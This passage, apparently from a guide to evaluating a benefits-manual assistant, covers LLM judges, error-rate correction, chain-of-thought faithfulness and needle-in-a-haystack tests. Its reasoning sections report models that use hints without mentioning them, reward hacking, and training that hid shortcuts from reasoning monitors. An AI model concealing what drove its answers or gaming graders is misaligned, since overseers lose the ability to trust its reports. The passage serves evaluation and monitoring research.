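Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, a judge that uses human labels as examples. When FaithJudge grades a summary, its prompt contains the source article and other models' summaries of the same article. For each of those summaries, the prompt also includes the words that annotators marked, the related part of the source, and the label (unwanted, benign or questionable). The judge therefore has examples of the mistakes this article tends to cause and how people classified them.

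The researchers tested FaithJudge on a version of FaithBench with 75 articles and ten summaries of each. The judge graded each summary after seeing the other nine summaries of the same article with their labels. The researchers calculated accuracy only on summaries that most annotators had considered either unwanted or fully consistent. The table compares each model's balanced accuracy under FaithJudge with its best result from three earlier prompts that included no labelled examples.

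| Model acting as judge | Best earlier prompt | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| o3-mini-high | 68.8% | 84.0% |

All but the small Llama model improved by about nine points or more. The best small classifier trained to detect hallucinations reached 66.7%. These figures are low partly because Bao and colleagues chose articles on which existing detectors, including GPT-4o, disagreed. On RAGTruth's summaries, which nobody had selected for difficulty, GPT-4o reached 85.1% without any examples.

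With OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini-high, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries (81% sensitivity) and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones (87% specificity), so it tended to miss hallucinations more often than it raised false alarms. Adding more labelled examples to the prompt raised sensitivity considerably and lowered specificity slightly. The judge handled benign cases inconsistently, flagging 34 and passing 50.

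FaithJudge's ranking of ten models was also closer to the human ranking. It ordered six of the 45 pairs of models differently from the human labels, compared with 16 for the detector behind the public leaderboard of Vectara, where most of the researchers worked.

The method requires labelled answers to the same source and task, so it suits a fixed test set. The benefits company could have people label the answers that several earlier versions gave to its 400 questions, then show those labels to the judge whenever it tests a new version. It would have to review the labels whenever the manual changed. The method can't help in the same way when an employee asks a question that has no labelled answers.

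### How judges go wrong

Changing the judge can change a score far more than improving the system does. *DRACO* had three models grade the same reports from seven systems. The best system, made by the search company Perplexity, scored 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. For each of the seven systems, the highest and lowest judges' scores differed by 17 to 27 points. Repeated runs did not reveal these differences, because the main judge's scores varied by less than half a point between runs.

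The three judges agreed on the order of the top four systems. Lower down, Gemini ranked OpenAI's o3 research system above Claude Opus 4.5, while the other two ranked it below. The effect of changing the judge varies between benchmarks. In *DREAM* (2026), another benchmark for research systems, it moved scores only slightly and left the ranking largely intact. A company that replaces its judge should regrade the old version of its assistant with the new judge before comparing it with a new version.

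Judges may also favour models from their own family. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a direct test in which Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading output. Anthropic told it either that Claude had written the transcript or that another company's model had. It graded the same transcripts 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told Claude was the author. This effect is small, and leaving out the author's name should prevent it. The test does not measure whether a judge prefers a familiar style when the author is not named.

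Other evidence on that question is mixed. In *DRACO*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the two plain Claude systems 10 and 12 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro did, and no other system more than five points higher. This looks like family preference, but two Perplexity systems that also ran on Claude models gained only three and five points. When Tamber and colleagues compared three judges from different companies, none ranked itself as the model with the fewest hallucinations.

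An answer's length may also influence the judge. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* cites earlier work on judges that respond to an answer's length or its position in the prompt. In *DRACO*, which uses detailed grading criteria, the longest reports did not score highest. They averaged about 25,000 tokens and scored 52.1%, while the top system's reports averaged under 9,000 tokens. But the reports also differed in quality. To measure the effect of length alone, the company could add two accurate sentences from the manual to each of 100 labelled answers and count how many of the judge's verdicts change. None should, because the additions are faithful and leave any existing error in place.

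### Correcting a measured rate

Once the company knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the judge's estimate of the rate of unfaithful answers. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and the test set contains 16 unfaithful answers and 384 faithful ones. On average, the judge correctly flags 80% of the unfaithful answers (12.8) and wrongly flags 5% of the faithful ones (19.2). That makes 32 flags, or 8% of the test set, which is twice the true rate of 4%. Most of the flags are false alarms because faithful answers are so much more common.

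The same reasoning gives a general equation:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving it for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the company's figures, this is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.75 = 0.04. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. It has long been used to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They count a correct answer as the positive result, so their "sensitivity" is what this section calls specificity, and their "specificity" is what it calls sensitivity.

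This judge overestimates the unfaithful rate when the true rate is below 20% and underestimates it when the true rate is higher. If 40% of answers were unfaithful, it would flag only 35% of all answers.

A corrected rate also needs a margin of error that accounts for the limited number of test answers and of labels used to estimate sensitivity and specificity. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals based on the judge's raw score almost never contained the true value, while their corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The corrected intervals can be wide. If the company had estimated its judge's error rates from 100 unfaithful and 100 faithful answers, the formula from Lee and colleagues would give an interval of 0% to about 10% for the true rate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because a small error in it applies to all 384 faithful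 answers. When the rate is this low, the company should use most of its labels on faithful answers.

People could instead label all 400 test answers and skip the judge. This would take only twice as many labels and give a margin of about two percentage points either way. Lee and colleagues found that a corrected judge compares best with human labels alone when about half of the answers are correct, and that it needs high sensitivity and specificity to beat them. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. A judge is most useful to the company if it can test many versions of the assistant without new labels each time, but this works only if its error rates stay the same.

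### When the correction fails

The denominator of the formula is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, also known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags faithful and unfaithful answers at the same rate. As J approaches 0, dividing by it magnifies every error in the other figures. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a J of 0.09 for a Mistral model that graded Gemma 3's answers to biology questions. The confidence interval included zero, so no formula can recover a reliable rate from that judge's verdicts.

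Even with a good judge, the formula can give an impossible result. If the company's judge flagged only 3% of answers, the formula would return −2.7%. This may happen by chance, or because the judge now raises fewer false alarms than it did when the company measured its specificity.

Correcting one model's scores with judge error rates measured on another model's answers is more dangerous, because nothing in the result looks wrong. The same Mistral judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's biology answers, four times the figure for Gemma 3. Fiedler shows that sharing error rates between the two models could make the better one appear worse, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie. In simulations with a weak judge, a large enough difference in J between models made the corrected comparison less accurate than the raw one.

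This could happen to the benefits company even with a much better judge. Suppose a new version of the assistant lowers the true rate of unfaithful answers from 4% to 3%, but it paraphrases the manual more freely, and the judge now wrongly flags 7% of faithful answers instead of 5%. The judge would flag about 9.2% of all answers. If the company corrected that figure using the old specificity, it would estimate a true rate of 5.6% and might reject the better version. To guard against this, Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference in J with its confidence interval. The models should not share error rates if the interval excludes zero, and sharing them may still be wrong if it includes zero.

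The 200 hard answers would also be a poor basis for the correction, because the judge probably makes more mistakes on them than on ordinary answers. They are still useful for improving the rules and the prompt. Labelling only the answers the judge flags would not work either, because it would never reveal the unfaithful answers the judge missed.

Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The company runs the judge on a large number of answers, has people label a random sample of them, and adjusts the judge's overall rate by its average error on the sample. For example, the judge might flag 8% of 10,000 live answers. In a random sample of 400, it flags 8.5%, but people find only 4% unfaithful. The judge's rate was 4.5 points too high on the sample, so the estimate for all the answers is 8% − 4.5% = 3.5%.

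A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge's verdicts receive. When the judge is poor, PPI++ lowers that weight and relies mainly on the human labels. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ stayed reliable where the formula with shared error rates failed, but it generally requires new labels for every model.

The labelled sample must also resemble the answers whose rate of unfaithfulness the company wants to estimate. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if unfaithful answers are more common in the labelled set than in the test set. The Rogan–Gladen formula avoids this bias if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. If the company labels a random sample from each new version, prediction-powered inference is the safer choice. If it instead builds one labelled set with extra unfaithful answers, to have enough to measure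 sensitivity, it should use the formula. It should then also label some answers from each new version to check that the judge's error rates have not changed.

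## Testing whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. These steps look like useful evidence for a release gate. If the benefits assistant quotes the 90-day rule and counts forward to a date, a reviewer will naturally assume that it found the date that way. A reviewer will also tend to assume that a model judge reached its verdict through the rationale it wrote beforehand. Reasoning faithfulness is whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. It is separate from faithfulness to a source, which depends only on whether the manual supports the answer.

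### Why good reasoning can mislead

A model's answer may not depend on its written steps, because the model can also draw on the question and the fetched passages. Suppose an employee asks what share of the cost of a crown the dental plan pays, and adds, "My manager thinks it's 50%." The assistant quotes the correct line of the manual and answers 50%. The answer passes a claim-by-claim check, but the assistant may have chosen it because of the manager's guess. If so, it might tell an employee whose manager thought 80% that the plan pays 80%, and quote the line about fillings in its reasoning instead.

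A reviewer who took the first answer's reasoning as proof that the assistant consults the manual would approve a system that agrees with whatever staff suggest. Researchers often make a similar assumption. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among medical AI papers, 16 of 42 did.

Written reasoning can also be unfaithful when the prompt doesn't suggest an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for cases in which a model gives the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. An assistant might answer "yes" when asked whether the dental wait is longer than the vision wait, and "yes" again when asked whether the vision wait is longer than the dental wait. Models trained to reason at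 length were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

### The hint test

Testers usually cannot tell what produced an ordinary answer. In a hint test they plant an influence themselves and check whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. Ask a question with fixed options, such as whether the wait for dental cover is 30, 60, 90 or 120 days. The assistant answers 90.
2. Ask it again in a new conversation, with a hint that points to another option: "A benefits specialist believes the answer is 30 days."
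3. Keep the case only if the answer switches to 30. Discard it if the assistant stays at 90 or moves to 60.
4. Check whether the reasoning in the second conversation mentions the specialist's opinion.

Suppose the company does this with 100 questions. The model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of them, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 14 of those cases, a rate of 35%. The other 60 questions do not count because there is no sign that the hint affected them. With only 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 50%.

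The company should report the 40 switches too. An assistant that switched on four questions would be safer than one that switched on 40, even if it mentioned the hint less often. Some switches may also be due to chance, since an unsure model can give different answers to the same question. Repeating the questions without a hint would show how often that happens. If four of the 40 switches were due to chance, and the assistant didn't mention the hint in any of those four, the mention rate would be 14/36, or 39%.

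Testers can give the model either a wrong answer or a correct one as a hint. A switch to a wrong hinted answer is easy to notice, but the reasoning then adds less information, because the answer itself already suggests that the hint had an effect. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) therefore uses correct answers as hints and counts the cases in which the hint changes the model's answer to the correct one. Someone who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether the model worked it out or copied it, so they have to rely on the reasoning to find out.

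### Results of hint tests

The best-known results come from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025; summarized in Young's *Lie to Me*, 2026). Chen and colleagues planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a longer explanation was not more likely to be complete.

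Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the grading to score well without doing the task properly. Training made models rely more on such hints, but their reasoning still mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar pattern in arithmetic problems where 75% of the training hints were correct. Ordinary training made the model follow wrong hints far more often, but it still rarely mentioned the hints. Four changes to the training method each raised the mention rate substantially.

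Young extended the hint test to 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each type of hint. In 10,276 cases, a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer to a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in these cases acknowledged the hint. The share that did ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used explained very little of the difference.

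The rates depend heavily on what counts as a mention. Young scored the same cases with a second method, which counted any reasoning that contained certain keywords as a mention and sent the rest to three model judges. The overall rate was 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and 82.6% with the second method.

| What the hint claimed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
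| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata listed it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expected it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had taken it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Reasoning that mentions the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds passes the keyword rule. Claude Sonnet 4 applied a stricter test, judging whether the reasoning depended on the hint. With the second method, the professor hint has the highest rate of the five, although Young concludes that models are least open about social pressure, such as an expert's opinion. Young also describes the ranking of models as stable, but Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and first with the other method.

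Results from different studies are even harder to compare. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the 39% from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The benefits company could use a hint test to compare two versions of its assistant if it kept the questions, hints and judge the same, but it could learn little from a published rate for the underlying model.

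It also matters which text the company reads, because an explanation in the final answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning itself. Using keywords alone, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero.

### Tests that cut short or alter the reasoning

A second kind of test changes the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes too. Suppose an employee asks how much they will pay for a $200 filling. The assistant writes that the plan pays 80%, that 80% of $200 is $160, and that the employee pays $40. The tester can delete everything after the first step and make the assistant answer immediately. If it still answers $40, it did not need the later steps. The tester can also change 80% to 50% and let the assistant continue. An answer of $100 would show that it relied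 on the altered step.

According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), cutting the reasoning short tests whether the model needs it, while planting an error in it tests whether the reasoning constrains what follows.

The altered text has to be believable, or the answer may change just because the text is garbled. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) changes one step, removes everything after it, and repeats this at different positions to find where a change has the most effect. The replacement must be within two tokens of the original's length and nearly as predictable to the model. *RFEval* (2026) counts a model as faithful only if inserted reasoning changes the position taken in its reasoning or answer, and if both the original and the altered response argue consistently from start to finish.

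The answer may stay the same for harmless reasons. The assistant still has the manual's passage in its context window, so it might correct the planted 50% and reach $40 again, which is what the company would want. A capable model may also do the sum without writing anything down. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examines an early measure of how much models depend on their reasoning. The concern in its title is that a score meant to measure unfaithfulness may partly reflect how good the model is at the task.

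A changed answer shows that the text affected the result, but the reasoning may still omit another influence. In the crown example, altering the quoted percentage might change the answer even though the manager's guess had led the assistant to quote that line.

The hint test has the opposite weakness, because it checks only whether the reasoning mentions the planted hint and counts any omission as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that an omission may mean only that the explanation is incomplete. On three small models from the Llama and Gemma families, the hint test classed as unfaithful at least 80% of the answers that switched after the hint was added. The researchers then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. The reasoning had affected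 those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

They also sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, that chance approached 90% for the Gemma model with 16 responses but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. Extra responses made little difference for hints hidden in metadata. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that much of the failure to mention hints is due to incomplete written reasoning. The 90% is less reassuring for a gate, because an employee receives only one response. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 responses would include at least one mention about 89% of the time.

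### When incomplete reasoning is still useful

Written reasoning can omit some influences on an answer and still help a reviewer catch bad behaviour. Researchers call this monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) follows earlier work in defining it as how accurately a monitor, usually another language model, can predict a particular property of what a model does. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that a monitor that read the reasoning could catch far more reward hacking than one that saw only actions and outputs.

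The most detailed case for this view is METR's 2025 *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, first replicated Anthropic's hint test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same results within the margin of error. It then replaced the questions with mathematics problems that had no answer options. It chose problems the model had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Many of the 131 clues were also puzzles that a model had to work through before using them.

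When a clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, the reasoning almost always showed the steps or mentioned the clue. METR found that three of 21,272 such responses plausibly did neither. This count treats reasoning as faithful if it shows every major step, even if it never mentions the clue. Under a stricter definition that requires a mention, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

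METR also built a monitor that saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue. It detected 99.3% of the responses that had used a clue and correctly passed 96.2% of those that had not. This is strong evidence that reasoning can be informative, but the test was easier than live use in some respects. The responses without clues came from problems the model could sometimes solve, so differences in problem difficulty may have helped the monitor. If only 1% of responses used a clue, about four in five of the monitor's alarms would be false.

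The benefits company can therefore rely on written reasoning more to reveal a fault than to rule one out. If the assistant writes that the manual doesn't mention adult braces but that most plans cover them, a reviewer has good reason to reject the answer. Reasoning that quotes the right page is weaker evidence that the answer is sound, so the reviewer still has to check the claims against the manual. A model can also follow a simple influence like the manager's suggestion without working through it in writing, so METR's near-perfect result for complex clues doesn't apply here.

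### How training changes what reasoning reveals

Even when written reasoning is informative, training can make it less so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

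Terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. Anyone who tracked only the wording would have concluded that the model was behaving better. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, there were about four times as many unmentioned ones by the end.

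In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The benefits company could make the same mistake on a smaller scale by training its assistant to avoid phrases such as "I'm guessing" in its reasoning. The phrases would become rarer even if the assistant guessed just as often.

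*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists accidentally using the reasoning in grading as one of several suspected threats to monitorability. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One possible reason is that newer models may be able to do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

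A result for one model may therefore not hold for its successor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers track five conditions that monitoring depends on, each with its own indicator, and look first at the earliest one that fails. A company that buys its model from a developer can't measure most of these conditions, but it can rerun its hint test whenever the model changes.

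## Building a needle-in-a-haystack test

The benefits assistant can use a rule in the manual only if the model finds it. A needle-in-a-haystack test checks whether the model can retrieve a fact planted in a long text. The test is quick to build, but a single sentence in the prompt can change the score by tens of percentage points.

### Where the test came from

An early version, called passkey retrieval, comes from *Landmark Attention* (2023), which introduced a new form of attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens to compute the next one. The researchers hid a random number between 1 and 50,000 among repetitions of a few sentences such as "The grass is green", and ended each prompt by asking for it. They ran 50 prompts at each length, with the number at random positions. The ordinary LLaMA 7B model found the number in texts up to slightly longer than its default training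 length of 2,048 tokens, but failed completely beyond that. The version with the new attention found it in far longer texts.

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied the position of that passage. Accuracy was highest when the passage came first or last and lower in between. With 20 or 30 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo's lowest accuracy was below the 56.1% it scored with no passages. In a simpler task, models had to look up one entry in a list of up to 300 pairs of random identifiers. Claude 1.3 did this almost perfectly, but several other models again did worst when the entry was in the middle.

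A tester has to try the whole range of depths, because models don't always do worst with needles in the middle. *HELMET* (2024) placed needles at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with needles near the end, and in long inputs they often recalled a needle in the middle better than one at the start.

Greg Kamradt's *Needle In A Haystack* (2023) varied both the length of the text and the depth of the needle. According to Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, Kamradt inserted into Paul Graham's essays about startups a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, then asked the model, "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?" Kamradt's charts, in *LLM Context Length Testing*, have one cell for each combination of length and depth, coloured by accuracy. The GPT-4 chart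 has 15 lengths and 15 depths, and the Claude 2.1 chart has 35 of each. GPT-4's recall began to drop in long texts when the needle was between 10% and 50% of the way down.

For newer models, these charts were soon almost entirely green. In 2024, Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* reported an average recall of 99.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both across all lengths and at 200,000 tokens. The test no longer separates leading models, but it is still useful for checking a particular system.

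### Constructing the test

The benefits company tests six lengths: 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000, 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. It uses ten depths and runs five trials for each combination of length and depth, or 300 in total.

The test first needs a haystack. Repeated filler is easy to produce at any length, but the needle is then the only sentence that differs. Books provide natural prose, and Bayram (2026) used public-domain books in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* because the study was about the models rather than any one kind of document. The company should use its own manual, so that the model has to find the needle among hundreds of similar rules and amounts, as it has to find answers in live use. The manual has about 250,000 tokens, so the longest haystack needs a few extra pages from another staff document. The shorter haystacks can come from a different part of the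 manual in each trial, so that the result does not depend on one chapter.

The needle must be something the model can't guess or know from training. "Dental cover starts after 90 days" would fail on both counts, and the manual already contains it. Bayram's needles give a new secret passphrase of five random letters and digits for every sample. The company could write "The claim code for a bicycle helmet is K7R2P" and change the code each time. This needle also suits a benefits manual better than a sentence about sandwiches. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, similarly matched the needle to the haystack by inserting invented medical facts into French biomedical documents.

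Two quick checks show whether the needle works. The model should never produce the code without any text, and should always produce it when given only the needle sentence. Liu and colleagues ran both checks on their Wikipedia questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% correctly from memory and 88.3% when given only the right passage. It answered the other 11.7% incorrectly even without a haystack, so the length of the text could not have caused those errors.

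Next, the company places the needle at set depths, for example 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. It should insert the needle between two sentences, because splitting a sentence would make it conspicuous. At 256,000 tokens, neighbouring depths are 25,600 tokens apart, or about 41 pages of the manual. Varying each depth slightly from trial to trial covers more of those pages.

The stated length has to include the instructions, the question and room for the answer. If the company fills the window with the manual and then adds the question, software may cut off the end of the prompt and remove the question. The company should shorten the haystack instead, as Bayram did. It also has to count tokens the way the tested model does. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) introduced ONERULER, a set of long-text tests in 26 languages. One Tamil document in it came to 42,124 tokens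 for Gemini and 103,990 for Qwen. Anyone comparing models therefore has to choose between giving them the same text and the same number of tokens. Kim and colleagues used equal token counts for their main results to measure the effect of length. The benefits company should use the same text, since every model it considers would have to read the same manual.

Every trial should use the same prompt template, with the question in the same place. When Liu and colleagues put the question both before and after the text, models became nearly perfect at looking up identifiers, but their results on the Wikipedia passages hardly changed. The company should copy its live assistant's settings and its order of question and text. If those settings make the model always choose the most probable token, repeating an identical prompt adds little information, so the five trials in a cell need different codes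 and positions.

Random codes make scoring simple, because software can check whether the reply contains the correct code. Kamradt's sandwich needle allowed many correct wordings, so GPT-4 graded Claude 2.1's answers. A model judge accepts paraphrases, but it costs more and makes errors.

Formatting can also change the result of exact matching. *HISA* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared its method for handling long texts with the one built into GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model. When the scorer ignored opening quotation marks, the *HISA* method scored 86.3% and the built-in one 84.0%. Under the stricter original rule, the built-in method scored higher, at 76.8% to 73.2%. The company should decide before the run whether to ignore quotation marks, spaces and capital letters.

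The last step is to plot accuracy with text length on one axis and the needle's depth on the other. If accuracy falls steadily as the text grows, length itself is probably the problem. If it falls at the same depth at every length, the model has a weak spot there.

### Trials with no needle

The 300 trials would not show whether the assistant invents a code when the manual has none. ONERULER tests for this with a text that contains four needles, none of which answers the question, so the correct reply is "none". The company could add 60 such trials, ten at each length, that ask for the bicycle helmet code when the text gives codes only for other items. If the model replies with a code, the company can check whether it came from the wrong line of the text or was invented.

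The prompt has to allow the answer "none", and trials that contain a needle should use the same wording, which makes them harder. Kim and colleagues found that allowing "none" lowered average accuracy by 32% at 128,000 tokens in trials that all contained a needle. Many of the errors were false "none" replies, particularly from OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

A test that leaves out the sentence will therefore overstate how well a careful assistant finds facts, because a careful assistant must be free to say that the manual has no answer. The company needs to report invented answers and false "none" replies separately, because a model that always answered "none" would be right in all 60 trials without a needle and wrong in all 300 with one.

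### What a green cell proves

Suppose the assistant finds the needle in all five trials of one cell, and the chart shows 100%. If its true success rate in that cell is *p*, the chance of five successes in a row is *p*⁵. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the rate at which that chance is only 5%:

*p*⁵ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

A true rate as low as 55% is therefore still compatible with a fully green cell. Combining cells gives a tighter bound, but only on their average:

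| Trials combined | Number, all successful | True average could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| One cell | 5 | 55% |
| One depth, all lengths | 30 | 90% |
| One length, all depths | 50 | 94% |
| Whole grid | 300 | 99% |

The 99% in the last row can hide a serious fault. If one cell had a true rate of 55% and the other 59 were perfect, the average would still be 99.25%. Kamradt's early charts had even less evidence per cell. The GPT-4 chart used two runs at the larger lengths, and two successes out of two are consistent with a true rate as low as 22%.

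To show that one cell succeeds at least 95% of the time, the company would need 59 successes out of 59. Doing this for every cell would take 3,540 trials and about 297 million tokens, compared with about 25 million for the original 300 trials. The company would do better to run the small grid first and then add trials at the length the live assistant uses. Similarly, if the assistant invents nothing in 60 trials without a needle, its true rate of invention could still be almost 5%.

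### How the score can mislead

Kamradt's question and needle share the words "thing to do in San Francisco", so a model can find the needle by matching the phrase. Staff rarely use the manual's wording. For example, an employee may ask about "getting money back for cycling gear" when the manual has "reimbursement of bicycle equipment". A high score on a test with shared words is weak evidence that a model can answer such questions. Researchers have built harder tests without shared words.

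A needle that looks out of place can also lower the score, as happened with Claude 2.1 in 2023. When Anthropic repeated Kamradt's test, the model scored 27%, often replying that the essays did not answer the question. When Anthropic began the model's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", the score rose to 98%, so the model could already find the sentence. Anthropic explained that training against unsupported claims had made the model less likely to rely on a single sentence that did not fit its surroundings.

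As a comparison, Anthropic asked about a line already in one of Graham's essays, on what Graham did a few hours before Yahoo announced it was buying his company. Claude 2.1 answered correctly without the added words, wherever the essay appeared. This supports the explanation, but the essay had long been public, so the model may have known the answer from training. A random code in a private manual rules that out. Memorisation is less of a problem when the model knows only the haystack. Bayram argues that a known book can't reveal a random code and would at most make the task slightly easier for every model.

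A second case involves Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024. VentureBeat quoted an Anthropic tester's account of a trial in which the needle was a sentence about the best pizza toppings and the haystack was about programming and startups. The model found the sentence but added that it seemed out of place and might be a joke or a test of attention. A scorer that looked only for the toppings would have marked the answer correct and missed the remark. If a model can tell that a sentence was planted, its score may not show how well it finds ordinary facts, which do not stand out. Both models are long obsolete, but an odd needle can still distort a current model's results.

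Silent truncation, in which software shortens a long input without reporting an error, can make a reliable model appear to miss needles. Suppose the company's software keeps only the last 128,000 tokens. At a length of 256,000, it cuts every needle at a depth of 5% to 45% before the model receives the text. If all the other trials succeed, the model scores 275 out of 300, or 92%, and seems slightly unreliable. The chart reveals the truncation, because half of one column is red and the rest of the grid is green. The company can confirm it by comparing the number of tokens it sent with the number the model received.

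### What the test is used for in 2026

Developers still use needle tests to check new attention methods. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, reduces this computation with an indexer, a small component that scores all earlier tokens and selects the 2,048 most relevant for the main attention step. If the indexer leaves out the needle, the model is likely to miss it.

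The indexer is slow on long texts because it scores every token. Xu and colleagues replaced it with a two-step search that first discards whole blocks of text, using an average for each block, and then scores the individual tokens in the remaining blocks. They compared this with the original indexer and with a cruder version that selected whole blocks without scoring their tokens. The test used lengths of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and depths from 0% to 100%.

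The original indexer was nearly perfect everywhere. The two-step search came close, with slight losses at extreme lengths and depths. The cruder version did noticeably worse, especially with needles in the middle. Since only the indexer had changed, the missed needles pointed to the way it selected text. On LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, the cruder version averaged 49.5 against 51.1 for the original, a small difference that does not show where the problem lies.

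However, the two-step search lowered the model's LongBench score for questions about a single document from 50.9 to 49.2, an effect the needle test did not capture.

Even a full grid can miss a fault that depends on a shift of a few tokens. Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Periodic Weak Spots*, tested DeepSeek-V4, which saves memory by producing one compressed entry for every four tokens of earlier text. They planted the same facts at slightly different positions in 128,000-token prompts. Accuracy rose and fell in a four-token cycle, with a gap of up to 40 percentage points between the best and worst positions. The gap persisted in the finished chat versions, though it was smaller than in the base models.

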